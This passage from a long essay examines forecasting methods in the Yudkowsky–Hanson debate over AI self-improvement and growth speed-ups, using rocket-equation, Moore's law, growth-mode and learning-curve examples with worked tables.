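| 3.0 | 23.0 | 95.6% | 4.4% |

Tsiolkovsky calculated the top exhaust speed, 5.7 km/s, from the energy released when hydrogen burns in oxygen. Real hydrogen engines reach about 4.4 km/s in a vacuum. He preferred a rocket that was 80% propellant, which would reach 9.2 km/s with his exhaust speed. With the real exhaust speed, the same rocket reaches only 7.1 km/s and falls back to Earth. His equation was correct, but the forecast was wrong because the exhaust speed he used was too high.

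A requirement supports a forecast of success or failure only when combined with knowledge of what engineers can build. *The Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005) used the rocket equation to explain why projects for a reusable single-stage spaceplane had failed after costing billions of dollars. It calculated that hydrogen and oxygen propellant would make up 92% of the launch mass, and concluded that the vehicles violated basic laws of physics and engineering. But the equation permits such a vehicle if its tanks, engines, wings and cargo fit into the remaining 8%. Whether anyone can make them that light depends on materials, so the answer can change as materials improve.

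The design can change too. Suppose the exhaust speed is 3.0 km/s, and the tanks and engines weigh 6% of the rocket. A single stage can't reach orbit, because everything except propellant can make up only 4.4% of its mass. Now split the rocket into two stages that each provide half of the speed needed, and drop the first when it is empty. When each stage ignites, 79.1% of the remaining mass has to be propellant. If that stage's tanks and engines take up another 6%, 14.9% is left to carry onward. After two stages, 2.2% of the take-off mass reaches orbit. A forecaster who concluded from the single-stage calculation that such fuel could never reach orbit would be wrong, because the calculation covers only one design.

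Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to understand how to do AI theory to get the full benefit of self-improvement, and he suggested as a standard that it could rewrite the leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He expected this ability to appear at about the same time as the ability to do what humans do in general, though he called his own sense of this untrustworthy. The standard is sensible, but no equation connects it to an AI's optimisation power. An engineer can use a rocket's exhaust speed and the mass of its tanks to calculate how far it falls short, but nobody can say how many bits an AI falls short of being able to redesign itself.

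### The direction of a change

Some causes push in a known direction even when nobody can calculate the size of their effect. Yudkowsky proposed the weak inside view for forecasts based on such causes, and he explained when to use it and when to use something else.

When every part of a problem is precisely predictable, forecasters can use what he calls the strong inside view and calculate a result that has never occurred before. Engineers plotted the path of the first Moon rocket this way, and they check the design of a computer chip this way before anyone makes it. He prefers the outside view when many earlier cases have similar causes and people tend to be too optimistic, as with building projects that run late. He reserves the weak inside view for new situations in which the underlying causes have changed. In these he would predict only that things should speed up, not that a doubling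 time should fall by half.

He also gave a rule for recognising such situations, which was that forecasters should distrust a trend they extend past a change in its causes, unless they have described those causes and not only the results. His main example was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended the graph to 2015. But he objected when the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended it beyond the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Human engineers had produced the whole trend so far, and by then they might not be the ones designing the chips.

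Yudkowsky and Hanson both relied on trends less than their argument suggested. Yudkowsky predicted that progress would speed up if minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, but he gave no number and didn't assume that growth would stay exponential. He said he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down. He then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth rates didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of this at between a quarter and a half, or one to two bits of surprise.

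The rule is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle which changes matter. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that Moore's law had held for a hundred years. A trend that long began before the transistor, so it had already continued through a complete change of technology. He would answer that the engineers' brains ran at the same speed throughout. That is a reasonable claim about which cause mattered most, but several explanations of Moore's law fit the same history.

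Yudkowsky admitted he could hardly think of a past case in which a trend and a weak inside view had given opposite answers. Nuclear weapons may be one. Nothing in the history of chemical explosives suggested a weapon millions of times as powerful for its weight. By 1939, physicists had good reason to expect one, because the fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy as the explosion of a kilogram of TNT. The case supports his rule, since the source of the energy had changed. But the physicists could also measure the energy of a single fission, so they could estimate the size of the change as well as its direction.

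Yudkowsky's best argument for a direction came two weeks later. He asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have gone differently if computers had become able to run a human-level researcher in 1970. Hanson pointed to his 1998 growth model, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought into a single total for labour. Yudkowsky replied that the model left out the effect of minds faster than human ones. He said software managers know that a hundred times as many people achieve far less than the original team would with a hundred times as many years.

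Hanson then gave an argument that doesn't require knowing how research responds to the speed or the number of researchers. Someone whose computers become a hundred times faster can run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many at the old speed, or combine the two. They will choose whatever works best, so the benefit must be at least as large as from speeding up the researchers alone. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat workers' speed separately.

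Yudkowsky then treated faster researchers as equivalent to speeding up time by the same factor, which is too strong. Chip factories and month-long experiments don't run faster because researchers think faster. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time is thinking, and the thinking becomes s times faster while the rest stays the same. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

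| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Progress speeds up in every case, so the direction of the change can be forecast safely. Its size depends almost entirely on how much of the work is thinking. Making thinking a million times faster rather than a hundred times faster adds little unless that share is very high. Fast researchers could also increase the effect by finding ways to need fewer experiments, but nobody can work out by how much from the concept alone.

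The argument is also limited to comparing fast engineers with slow engineers working on the same problem. It doesn't show that progress will be faster in the next decade than in the last, because the problems may be harder by then. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* pointed out that each generation of chips had needed more machine intelligence to design than the one before, just to keep the doubling time about the same. If every doubling took twice as much thought as the last, progress would return to its old pace about 20 doublings after a single million-fold increase in the engineers' speed. A computer that also improves itself might avoid this slowdown, but then the forecast depends on how fast it improves compared with how fast the problems get harder.

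The same commenter recalled that people who had bet on progress faster or slower than Moore's law had usually regretted it, and gave Ted Nelson's Xanadu, an early hypertext project, as an example. These were bets on computers designed by human engineers, a case where Yudkowsky had already recommended trusting the graph. Readers also reasonably asked whether the weak inside view does better than chance when neither of the other methods works, a question that a few well-chosen examples can't answer.

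### Outcomes ruled out

A patent examiner can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears. After a full turn, every part is back where it started and the machine stores the same energy as before. By conservation of energy, it can't have given out more than it took in. The argument also covers machines nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only if the examiner counts every source of energy. Some clocks can run for years without attention, but they aren't exceptions to the law, because they wind themselves using small changes in air temperature.

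Evolution rules out rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. Rabbits descend from earlier mammals, and the first true mammals appear in the fossil record more than 300 million years after the Cambrian began. A single Precambrian rabbit fossil would therefore seriously challenge the theory. The theory doesn't predict which new fossil someone will find next year, but this forecast is very reliable because it combines a general principle with a well-dated record of the order in which animals appeared.

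Expected utility theory also rules out some kinds of agent. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple and swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, it ends up with what it had, minus three pence. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo about what utility means, Yudkowsky suggested working through a few dozen such cases to understand why the theory applies so widely. But this kind of example only excludes an agent that has circular preferences, accepts every swap and never loses money by doing so. It doesn't show that no agent has circular preferences, or that anyone will offer the swaps. A forecaster who wants to conclude that advanced AIs will have consistent preferences also has to show that something will put pressure on inconsistent ones.

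Yudkowsky listed several paths that AI "shouldn't" take if he was right about self-improvement. One was an AI that improves itself from a low level to that of a very smart human and then stops. He expected improvement to be rapid in that range and saw no reason for a limit there. Another was a large collection of specialised AIs that could do everything humans do only by working together. Because human skill in one field relies on abilities used in many others, he compared this to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A third was programmers pushing an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He didn't rule this out, but thought it unlikely and said it would count against his view to some degree.

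He deserves credit for publishing the list, since it gave other people something to check. But the support is much weaker than in the case of perpetual motion. An economy that makes only toasters helps illustrate why abilities might develop together, but nobody had measured how much of the work behind one human skill is also needed for another. Optimisation power doesn't help here, because a specialised system and a general one can have the same score.

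Some forecasts rule out an outcome mainly because it has no precedent. In 2021, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's models ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China on AI before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, explaining that he is sceptical that political events will go better than any have before. His scepticism may well be good judgment, but it is an outside view and gives much weaker grounds for ruling out an outcome than a conservation law would.

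Even a sound argument can fail as a forecast if something else happens first. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on the abstraction of recursive self-improvement and too little on the messiness of the real world. Yudkowsky answered that messiness helps a forecaster only if it shifts the result in a predictable direction. Ngo said that it does, because it makes the abstraction less applicable. Yudkowsky thought his mistake was making a correct argument about the wrong subject. He compared it to a company making a careful, perhaps excellent, plan for a million users, then failing because it can't hire enough programmers to build the product.

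Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast events is also assuming that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant, and that if this assumption is false, the whole argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that forecasters should learn to state the assumption explicitly. For a perpetual motion machine, the assumption is almost entirely safe, since no later invention can get around the conservation of energy. For a technology with several possible routes to the same result, it may be the least certain part of the forecast.

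### How precise a forecast can be

Yudkowsky once tried to make precise forecasts by extending Moore's law to find when computers would match the power of the human brain. He gave this up when he realised that the hardware an AI needs depends on how well the AI is designed. By December 2008 he thought that jumps, bottlenecks and sudden gains in computing power made it hopeless to calculate an AI's path, so he kept to qualitative predictions. Hanson agreed that mathematics and deep insights can be more powerful than fitting trends, but they disagreed about how much anyone could conclude before doing the mathematics.

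In one sense, a loose forecast needs less support than a specific one. "Progress will speed up" is true whenever "progress will double in speed" is true, and in many other cases, so it can't be less likely. The table for faster thinking is the best example, because the direction of change is the same for any share of thinking above zero. The direction is clear there because only one cause changes and everybody knows which way it pushes.

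When two causes push in opposite directions, the direction of the result depends on their sizes. If research speeds up tenfold but each improvement becomes twenty times harder to find, improvements will arrive half as often. So even a forecaster who wants to know only whether progress will be faster or slower has to estimate both effects. The estimates can be rough if one effect is a thousand times larger than the other, which is the sort of lopsided support that Yudkowsky asked for, but the forecaster still needs both to show that the difference is so large.

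A forecast can also sound loose while depending on a strong assumption about what is possible. Yudkowsky argued that the progress of a self-improving AI would probably be either too slow for people to notice much or too fast for them to respond. He didn't consider this a radical prediction, because only a narrow range of speeds lies between the two. Hanson compared the argument to a business plan based on many models of demand, almost all of which give either very slow or very fast growth. Even a 0.1% chance of fast growth would then justify a million-dollar investment, because the profits would be in the billions. Investors rightly distrust such plans, since very few million-dollar investments have earned billions.

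The probability of a forecast can depend heavily on which speeds are considered possible. Suppose that an AI's abilities could double in any time from a second to a million years, with every factor of ten equally likely. The range from a month to ten years, in which people would see the change and have time to react, then has a probability of about 15%. If experience justifies considering only times between a month and a century, the same range has a probability of 68%. The forecast is equally broad in both cases, and the forecaster has learned nothing more about AI. Leaving out past growth rates doesn't make every speed equally likely, even if they are a poor guide to the right range, as Yudkowsky believed.

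Loose forecasts also fail in more ordinary ways. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk, arguing that his field had lost touch with reality. Costello and Forney suggest that he was right about the algebraic codes most theorists then studied, which had reached diminishing returns, but he was wrong about coding as a whole. Shannon's formula showed that codes could reduce the energy per bit by up to 11.2 dB at an error rate of one in 100,000, while practical decoders of the time could achieve only about 6 dB. Irwin Jacobs, in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding. Such circuits would let engineers use the room for improvement that the formula had revealed.

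To bring numbers into his own argument, Yudkowsky later proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) writing down formal curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that each side could state which curves it thought history had already ruled out. Such a curve could supply the numbers needed to forecast self-improvement, as exhaust speed does for a rocket. Without one, the argument from faster thinking supports the conclusion that progress would speed up, but it doesn't show whether people would have days or decades to respond.

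## Whether a concept must first prove itself on familiar cases

Hanson accepted reasoning about causes, but he objected that Yudkowsky did it with his own concepts, which few other analysts used and nobody had tested on a wide range of events. Economists who study growth had spent decades comparing their concepts with data. Hanson thought forecasters should rely on the economists' concepts until somebody showed that the new ones worked.

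### The case for vetting

Hanson set out the argument in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a short post from his December 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. "Near" subjects are ones that people know a lot about, and "far" subjects are ones they know little about. The reasoning goes like this:

- People can invent new abstractions much more easily than they can find useful ones.
- They can find out which ones are useful only by testing them, and this is easiest on subjects they know well.
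- Subjects such as the distant future offer too little data for a good test.
- Forecasters should therefore approach the distant future with concepts that have already worked on familiar subjects.

Hanson gives the example of the vast voids that astronomers seem to see in the distant universe. He says anyone who explains them with a new kind of matter should ask where people could find or make some of it nearby, and shouldn't have much confidence in the theory before doing so. He gave similar advice to companies that asked whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can forecast distant topics. He thinks they can, but says a company that doubts it should test the markets on questions that produce many similar forecasts in a short time and allow comparison with other methods.

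In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson argues that educated people trust abstract ideas too much because they gain more status by showing that they understand such ideas than by noticing where the ideas fail. He describes the lack of vetting as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests simple tests, such as trying an abstraction on examples or checking its conclusions against those of a related abstraction. These tests needn't take decades. Within four years, readers had tried Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power on lottery tickets, printers and kings, and found that it gave some odd scores.

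A reader of the essay pointed out that respected and learned people ran medicine before the 20th century and physics before the 17th, and got almost everything wrong. The reader thought that only checks such as experiments or proofs protect a field from fashion. This is a fair correction to the way Hanson sometimes argued. In 2008 he recommended growth theory partly because hundreds of researchers had worked on it full-time for decades, but the amount of work doesn't show how many wrong ideas their tests would have caught.

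Growth theory, for example, usually assumes that productivity grows exponentially, by a steady percentage of its current level. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by a steady amount instead. If productivity starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, it reaches 269 after 50 years. If it gains 2 points a year, it reaches only 200. They studied total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, so their result doesn't directly refute a forecast about the size of the world economy. But it suggests that economists relied for decades on a poor description of some of their most familiar data. Hanson could reply that other economists found the problem by testing, as he recommends.

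### What Hanson's own concepts predicted

Hanson's best-known forecast, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), shows what he had in mind. He modelled two million years of estimated world product, the value of everything the world produces, as a series of modes, each with its own constant doubling time. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

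| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, but the model gives 6.3 years for industry because it treats the change from farming to industry as unfinished. Hanson then supposed that the next speed-up would be as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years (329 weeks) by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

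He presented the idea to engineers ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. This time he started from the observed doubling time of 15 years, used speed-ups of 60 and 250 times, and forecast that the economy would double in "a week to a month". His figures don't quite support this, because 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and 15 years divided by 60 is about three months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes a statement by Hanson that is closer to the arithmetic. It gives a doubling time of a few months or less, after a transition sometime in the next few centuries.

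The date was always the weaker part of the forecast. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new growth mode already seemed overdue. If industry lasted 16 doublings, as the growth of brains had, the new mode would arrive by around 2075.

Hanson also tested his method with a hindcast, a forecast made using only data up to a past date and then compared with what followed. He fitted two versions of the model to data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold in the 20th century.

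| Version of the model | Forecast of growth, 1900–2000 | Possible doubling times for the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Four modes added together | 35-fold | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
| Three modes with adjustable transitions | 22-fold | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

Hanson preferred the version with adjustable transitions, which gives the famous forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks. But it did much worse in the hindcast, mainly because it placed the change to industry 40 years too late. The version that did well allows a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years.

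A harder test would be to forecast a mode before it began. Somebody in 1700 with the first three rows of Hanson's first table could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups, and so forecast a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. The true figure was 15 years, or 6.3 on Hanson's model. This would have been a remarkably good forecast for an economy that had been doubling every 900 years. But the forecast date would have been poor, because if farming had lasted for nine doublings, as hunting did, it would have dominated until about the year 3200. The test is also biased in the method's favor, since Hanson chose the modes knowing how history had turned out.

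In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz doubted that two transitions in human history reveal a law to extrapolate. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil replied that forecasters can't simply assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so they need some model. Hanson was more cautious than the precision of his numbers suggests. In a later version of his paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and in 2008 he put the chance that the series would break as high as one half.

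In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applied another familiar concept to AI, the "lumpiness" of innovation, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance that it arrives next year is about 0.5%, which Hanson thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on 100 separate steps of about two years each, the total will typically be within 20 years or so of the average, and there is almost no chance of an early surprise. Hanson argued that innovation mostly comes in small steps. Even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and the few most cited academic papers receive only a small share of all citations.

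He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. A century now looks far too long. *Roundup #80* describes a 2026 survey in which economists, AI experts, the general public and forecasters with strong track records had similar expectations for 2030. They thought AI would probably be able to do programming tasks that take a person five days, write high-quality novels and run laboratories with some independence.

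The error may not come from the concept of lumpiness, which describes how much the arrival date could vary around an average but doesn't supply the average. Hanson based his average on what AI researchers told him about their progress so far. If progress came in many small steps that were much quicker than he thought, he could have been right about lumpiness and still wrong about the date by most of a century.

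### Cases that familiar concepts miss

When Hanson proposed his rule, Yudkowsky asked how he would have used it to forecast the arrival of human intelligence, with only the concepts that somebody could have tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what such a forecaster would have known, and that some possible forecasters might not have had enough evidence to do "a decent job".

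This concession is important because a forecaster who follows the rule may have nothing useful to say about the largest changes. Hanson's own method would have failed before humans appeared, because the only mode on record was the growth of animal brains, so there was no earlier speed-up to extrapolate.

But the example doesn't show that untested concepts would have done better. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had discussed a similar case, the first molecule that copied itself, and he didn't claim that he would have foreseen what followed. An observer who knew only stars and chemistry might have understood the copying and still expected it never to spread beyond the tidal pool. Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson's advice would have helped anyone foresee the financial crisis of 2008. It probably would have, since property prices had crashed before and economists knew a good deal about what happens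 when buyers have borrowed heavily.

Yudkowsky gave a better reply in the comments on one of Hanson's earlier posts. He argued that causal models can describe something unlike anything in history if its parts are similar enough to parts people already know. The chemist's prediction about Socrates and the hemlock was of this kind. On this view, each part of the explanation has to pass the test, even if the event as a whole is completely new. Hanson's rule seems compatible with this. This standard also gives Yudkowsky a difficult task, because nobody had tested the parts of his forecast, such as how quickly improvements get harder to find.

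In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky questioned the evidence for relying on past cases. Much of that evidence comes from students' homework, where each new assignment resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. He compared this to predicting the next ball drawn from a barrel after many similar draws. Hunting, farming and industry are only a few cases, and they differ greatly from one another and from self-improving AI. He concluded that the success of past cases in predicting homework is hardly evidence that they would predict AI better than causal reasoning.

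This applies Hanson's rule to itself, since people have tested the advice to trust familiar concepts mainly on familiar cases. Hanson replied that he had never treated his growth projection as conclusive. He had similarly written in *Parsing The Parable* that inside and outside views are typically of roughly equal value. He thought the real issue was how well grounded each abstraction is, and he asked Yudkowsky what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out and how well they had worked for other people.

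Even a well-tested concept helps only if it suits the case. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. People would answer by working out the effects of the blast, not by noting that economic transitions have always taken much longer than an explosion. They could say whether the history of growth was relevant only after they had worked out those effects. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* therefore asks what rule Hanson uses to decide when a growth trend applies. In the comments, Hanson answered that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change, only uncertainty. That is a good reason to use the trend as a starting point, but it doesn't explain how to decide when the trend applies.

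The choice of trend can matter more than the decision to use one. On a 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the guests Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered extending the share of the economy that AI has automated, an approach they associated with Hanson. That share is so small that the answer would be centuries. They preferred to compare the number of core abilities AI still lacks with the number it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years, which also extends a familiar record but gives a result that differs by generations.

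### How far a standard model can be changed

Hanson's 1998 model of machine intelligence added computers that can do human jobs to a simple growth model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that it left out faster minds, and asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it became "unvetted". He also asked whether Hanson would consider somebody else's model of faster researchers just as good if it added no more new assumptions than Hanson's did. Yudkowsky worried that people would call models unvetted only when they disliked the conclusions, so he asked Hanson to state his criterion.

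Hanson answered that economists' standard practice is to start with a single total for labour. This explains why his model didn't treat speed separately, but it isn't a criterion. He also objected to Yudkowsky's word "verify", which would mean establishing that a concept is correct. He asked only that people vet and validate a concept by comparing it with data and with rival concepts. His test isn't open to the objection that several explanations can fit the same history, because more than one concept can pass it. But passing therefore gives a forecaster less assurance.

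A single assumption can decide the result, so counting assumptions wouldn't work as a criterion. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum starts from the well-supported idea that machines replace some workers and make others more valuable. When mass-produced cars arrived in the 1920s, saddle makers earned less and machinists earned more. So far, Hanson wrote, the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. He then pictured human jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. If the sea reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of jobs at once, and the economy begins to grow much faster. Economists have long studied the replacement of workers, but nobody has seen such a plateau. Hanson expected one if the cheapest intelligent machines were computer copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most tasks.

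Hanson's growth modes also combine old and new ideas. Exponential growth is standard, and so is the formula he used to join one mode to the next. But he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled the long history of humanity as a sequence of such modes. By his own rule, then, the abstraction behind his most famous forecast was new, and he applied it to the distant future with only three past speed-ups to test it on.

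Hanson could defend his model by saying he built it from parts other economists had tested. This is a good defence, but Yudkowsky could use it too, because his claim about faster researchers rests partly on what software managers have learned from experience. Judging both models fairly would mean checking which familiar cases support each new part. By that standard, Hanson's plateau and Yudkowsky's assumption that improvements stay easy to find are both weak.

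Using standard parts doesn't lead to a single forecast either. In one worked example from Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the economy doubles every 18 months, at least 30 times slower than the roughly two weeks his growth modes suggest. A third model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), explains fast growth through investment. People's preference for having things sooner normally limits growth, but in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits investment. Economists as a group don't share his expectation of explosive growth. In the survey that *Roundup #80* describes, only the AI experts predicted a major acceleration.

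### The burden of proof

Yudkowsky accepted part of Hanson's demand. He said that he used concepts he could check against history whenever he could, and gave the example of his claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. His evidence was that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson replied that this was far from sufficient, though he thought a proper study of the question could be published. Hanson was right, because the ratio shows how much larger the brain became but not how much selection this took or how much ability each increase added. A biologist could try to find out, so Yudkowsky could have supported the claim better before he relied on it.

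Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave almost no empirical evidence for its warnings about AI. A reader replied that if a future technology logically implies certain risks, the lack of evidence doesn't refute the warnings. This is true of the argument's logical steps, which need no data. But the argument also needs premises about how real AI systems will behave, and logic can't supply those.

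To see how much vetting can achieve, suppose that only one new abstraction in 20 is useful, and that a test passes 90% of the useful ones and 20% of the useless ones.

| What has happened to the abstraction | Chance that it is useful |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | 5% |
| It has failed one test | 0.7% |
| It has passed one test | 19% |
| It has passed two independent tests | 52% |
| It has passed three independent tests | 83% |

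The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hanson was entitled to put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. If useful abstractions are rare, other people have little reason to rely on a new one until its proposer shows that it works. But on the same numbers, an untested abstraction is about seven times as likely to be useful as one that has failed a test. If the possible harm is large enough, even a 5% chance that an abstraction is useful may justify looking into it.

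Astronomers once faced this problem with two proposed elements. In the 1860s they saw a yellow line in the Sun's light and green lines in the light of certain nebulae. They couldn't match either to any substance on Earth, so they proposed an unknown element for each. In 1895 the chemist William Ramsay found the Sun's element, helium, in a uranium mineral. The element in the nebulae, which astronomers called nebulium, doesn't exist. In 1927 Ira Bowen showed that its lines come from ordinary oxygen, in gas far thinner than any that chemists had worked with. In 1890, when nobody had found either element on Earth, an astronomer would have been right not to rely on helium but wrong to conclude that it didn't exist.

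## When several explanations fit the same history

A concept can pass every test on familiar cases and still mislead a forecaster, because a rival concept may have passed the same tests. Yudkowsky raised this problem in December 2008, in his reply to Hanson's rule about testing near and applying far. He called it underconstraint: several abstractions fit the same data but imply different futures. It causes little trouble with atoms, which behave very regularly, but Yudkowsky thought it got worse with things like economies, which result from many moving parts.

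### What the data leave open

His main example was a kind of growth model in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If there are N ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

N!/(3!(N − 3)!).

A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations of three, and a thousand give about 166 million. Nobody could explore them all, so growth in these models depends on how many people are looking for ideas and hardly at all on how many are left to find.

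Yudkowsky pointed out that the models make no further use of the formula. They only need to assume that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, so the historical data can test only that assumption. A model in which people combine ideas in pairs would fit the data just as well, and so would one that doesn't explain where ideas come from. He also doubted the assumption itself, since he had friends in venture capital who would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas.

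Hanson asked whether this made the whole field useless, or made Yudkowsky's own abstractions just as good. Yudkowsky answered that the theory might be fine for an economy that spends its usual share of income on research. But if someone uses it to predict what happens when research becomes far cheaper, the answer depends on how the supply of ideas behaves, which is the part of the theory nobody has tested.

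Moore's law has the same weakness, and Yudkowsky gave three readings of the law. Computing power might grow with calendar time. It might grow with investment in factories and research, which could have been rising even faster, making each doubling cost more than the last. Or it might grow with the effort of human researchers who think at a certain speed.

Suppose, for example, that spending has doubled every 18 months and computing power every 24. Each doubling of computing power has then needed about 2.5 times as much spending as the one before. If chip companies now hold their budgets constant, a forecaster who thinks the trend depends only on time will expect the next two doublings to take two years each. A forecaster who thinks investment drives the trend will expect them to take 3.3 and 8.3 years. If engineers start to think a hundred times faster for the same pay, only a forecaster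 who attributes the trend to research effort will expect progress to speed up.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about running the researchers on computers is a good reason to reject calendar time alone as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the trend to attribute to money and how much to thinking.

Even an abstraction with no rivals can be used to forecast the future in more than one way. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the growth of computing to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. According to Yudkowsky, this put its arrival at around 2008. The forecast was far too early, even though the supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than Moravec had expected. Moravec had written at length about how much computing power the brain uses, but much less about whether an AI would need the same amount,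 or whether to expect one as soon as a supercomputer reached that amount.

That last choice can move the date by decades. Suppose the first machine to match a brain costs 10,000 times what an ordinary research group can afford. If the cost of computing halves every two years, such groups will have to wait another 27 years to buy one. A forecaster could defend either date using the same estimate of the brain and the same trend. Yudkowsky, who had given up making such forecasts, called Moore's law a red herring in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from 2008.

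Yudkowsky also told Hanson that people who criticise the strength of others' abstractions should ask how well the data constrain their own. This question is a problem for his own forecast. He wrote that he could have rested his whole case on the steep rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans, and that the case would then have sounded like verified history. But that rise could have happened because a modest change in brain design produced a huge gain in intelligence, or because human brains are only a little better and language lets people accumulate what others have learned. If the second explanation is right, an AI trained on human writing already has most of the benefit, and improving its design further might add much less.

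### Two laws of falling cost

Manufacturing costs show the problem more exactly, because the rival explanations are equations. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several such equations on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. The two best known are

- Moore's form, C = C₀e^(−mt), in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year
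- Wright's form, C = Bx^(−w), in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Here C is the cost of one unit, t is time in years, and x is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. C₀, B, m and w are constants. Moore's form generalises Moore's law from transistors to any product. Theodore Wright proposed his form in 1936 for aircraft, and people usually explain it as learning by doing. The choice between them matters to anyone deciding whether to subsidise a technology, because under Moore's form the cost will fall whatever buyers do, whereas under Wright's they can bring it down sooner by ordering more.

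Now suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's form gives

C = B(x₀e^(gt))^(−w) = (Bx₀^(−w))e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's form with m = wg. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied, and that the measured values of w were close to m/g, as Sahal's argument requires. Not surprisingly, the two forms also did almost equally well when the researchers tested them on past data.

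Consider a product that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Then 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is 0.322. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, m is 0.322 × 0.30, or 0.097. While growth stays at that rate, an analyst with a century of perfect records could not tell which form was right. Now suppose growth drops to 0.10 a year. The table gives the cost as a percentage of its level when growth slowed.

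| Years since the slowdown | Moore's form | Wright's form, if cumulative production slows at once | Wright's form, if only annual output slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| 5 | 62% | 85% | 71% |
| 10 | 38% | 72% | 56% |
| 20 | 14% | 53% | 38% |

After ten years of slower growth, the cost under Wright's form is nearly twice the cost under Moore's. The last column is more realistic because annual production is usually what slows. Growth in the cumulative total then slows gradually, and a year after the change the two forms still differ by less than one percentage point. A company that relied on the wrong form might have built its factories before the gap became obvious.

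Combining both causes in one equation doesn't solve this problem. If cost falls at a rate a through the passage of time and at wg through production, we can estimate only the sum, a + wg, from the records. Any pair of values that adds up to 0.097 fits this industry perfectly. If time and production each account for half of the fall, and the growth of cumulative production slows immediately, the cost after ten years will be 53% of its starting value. Nagy and colleagues tried a combined equation of this kind, proposed by Nordhaus, but removed it from their comparison because it fitted past data well and then made large, inconsistent errors on data that hadn't been used to fit it.

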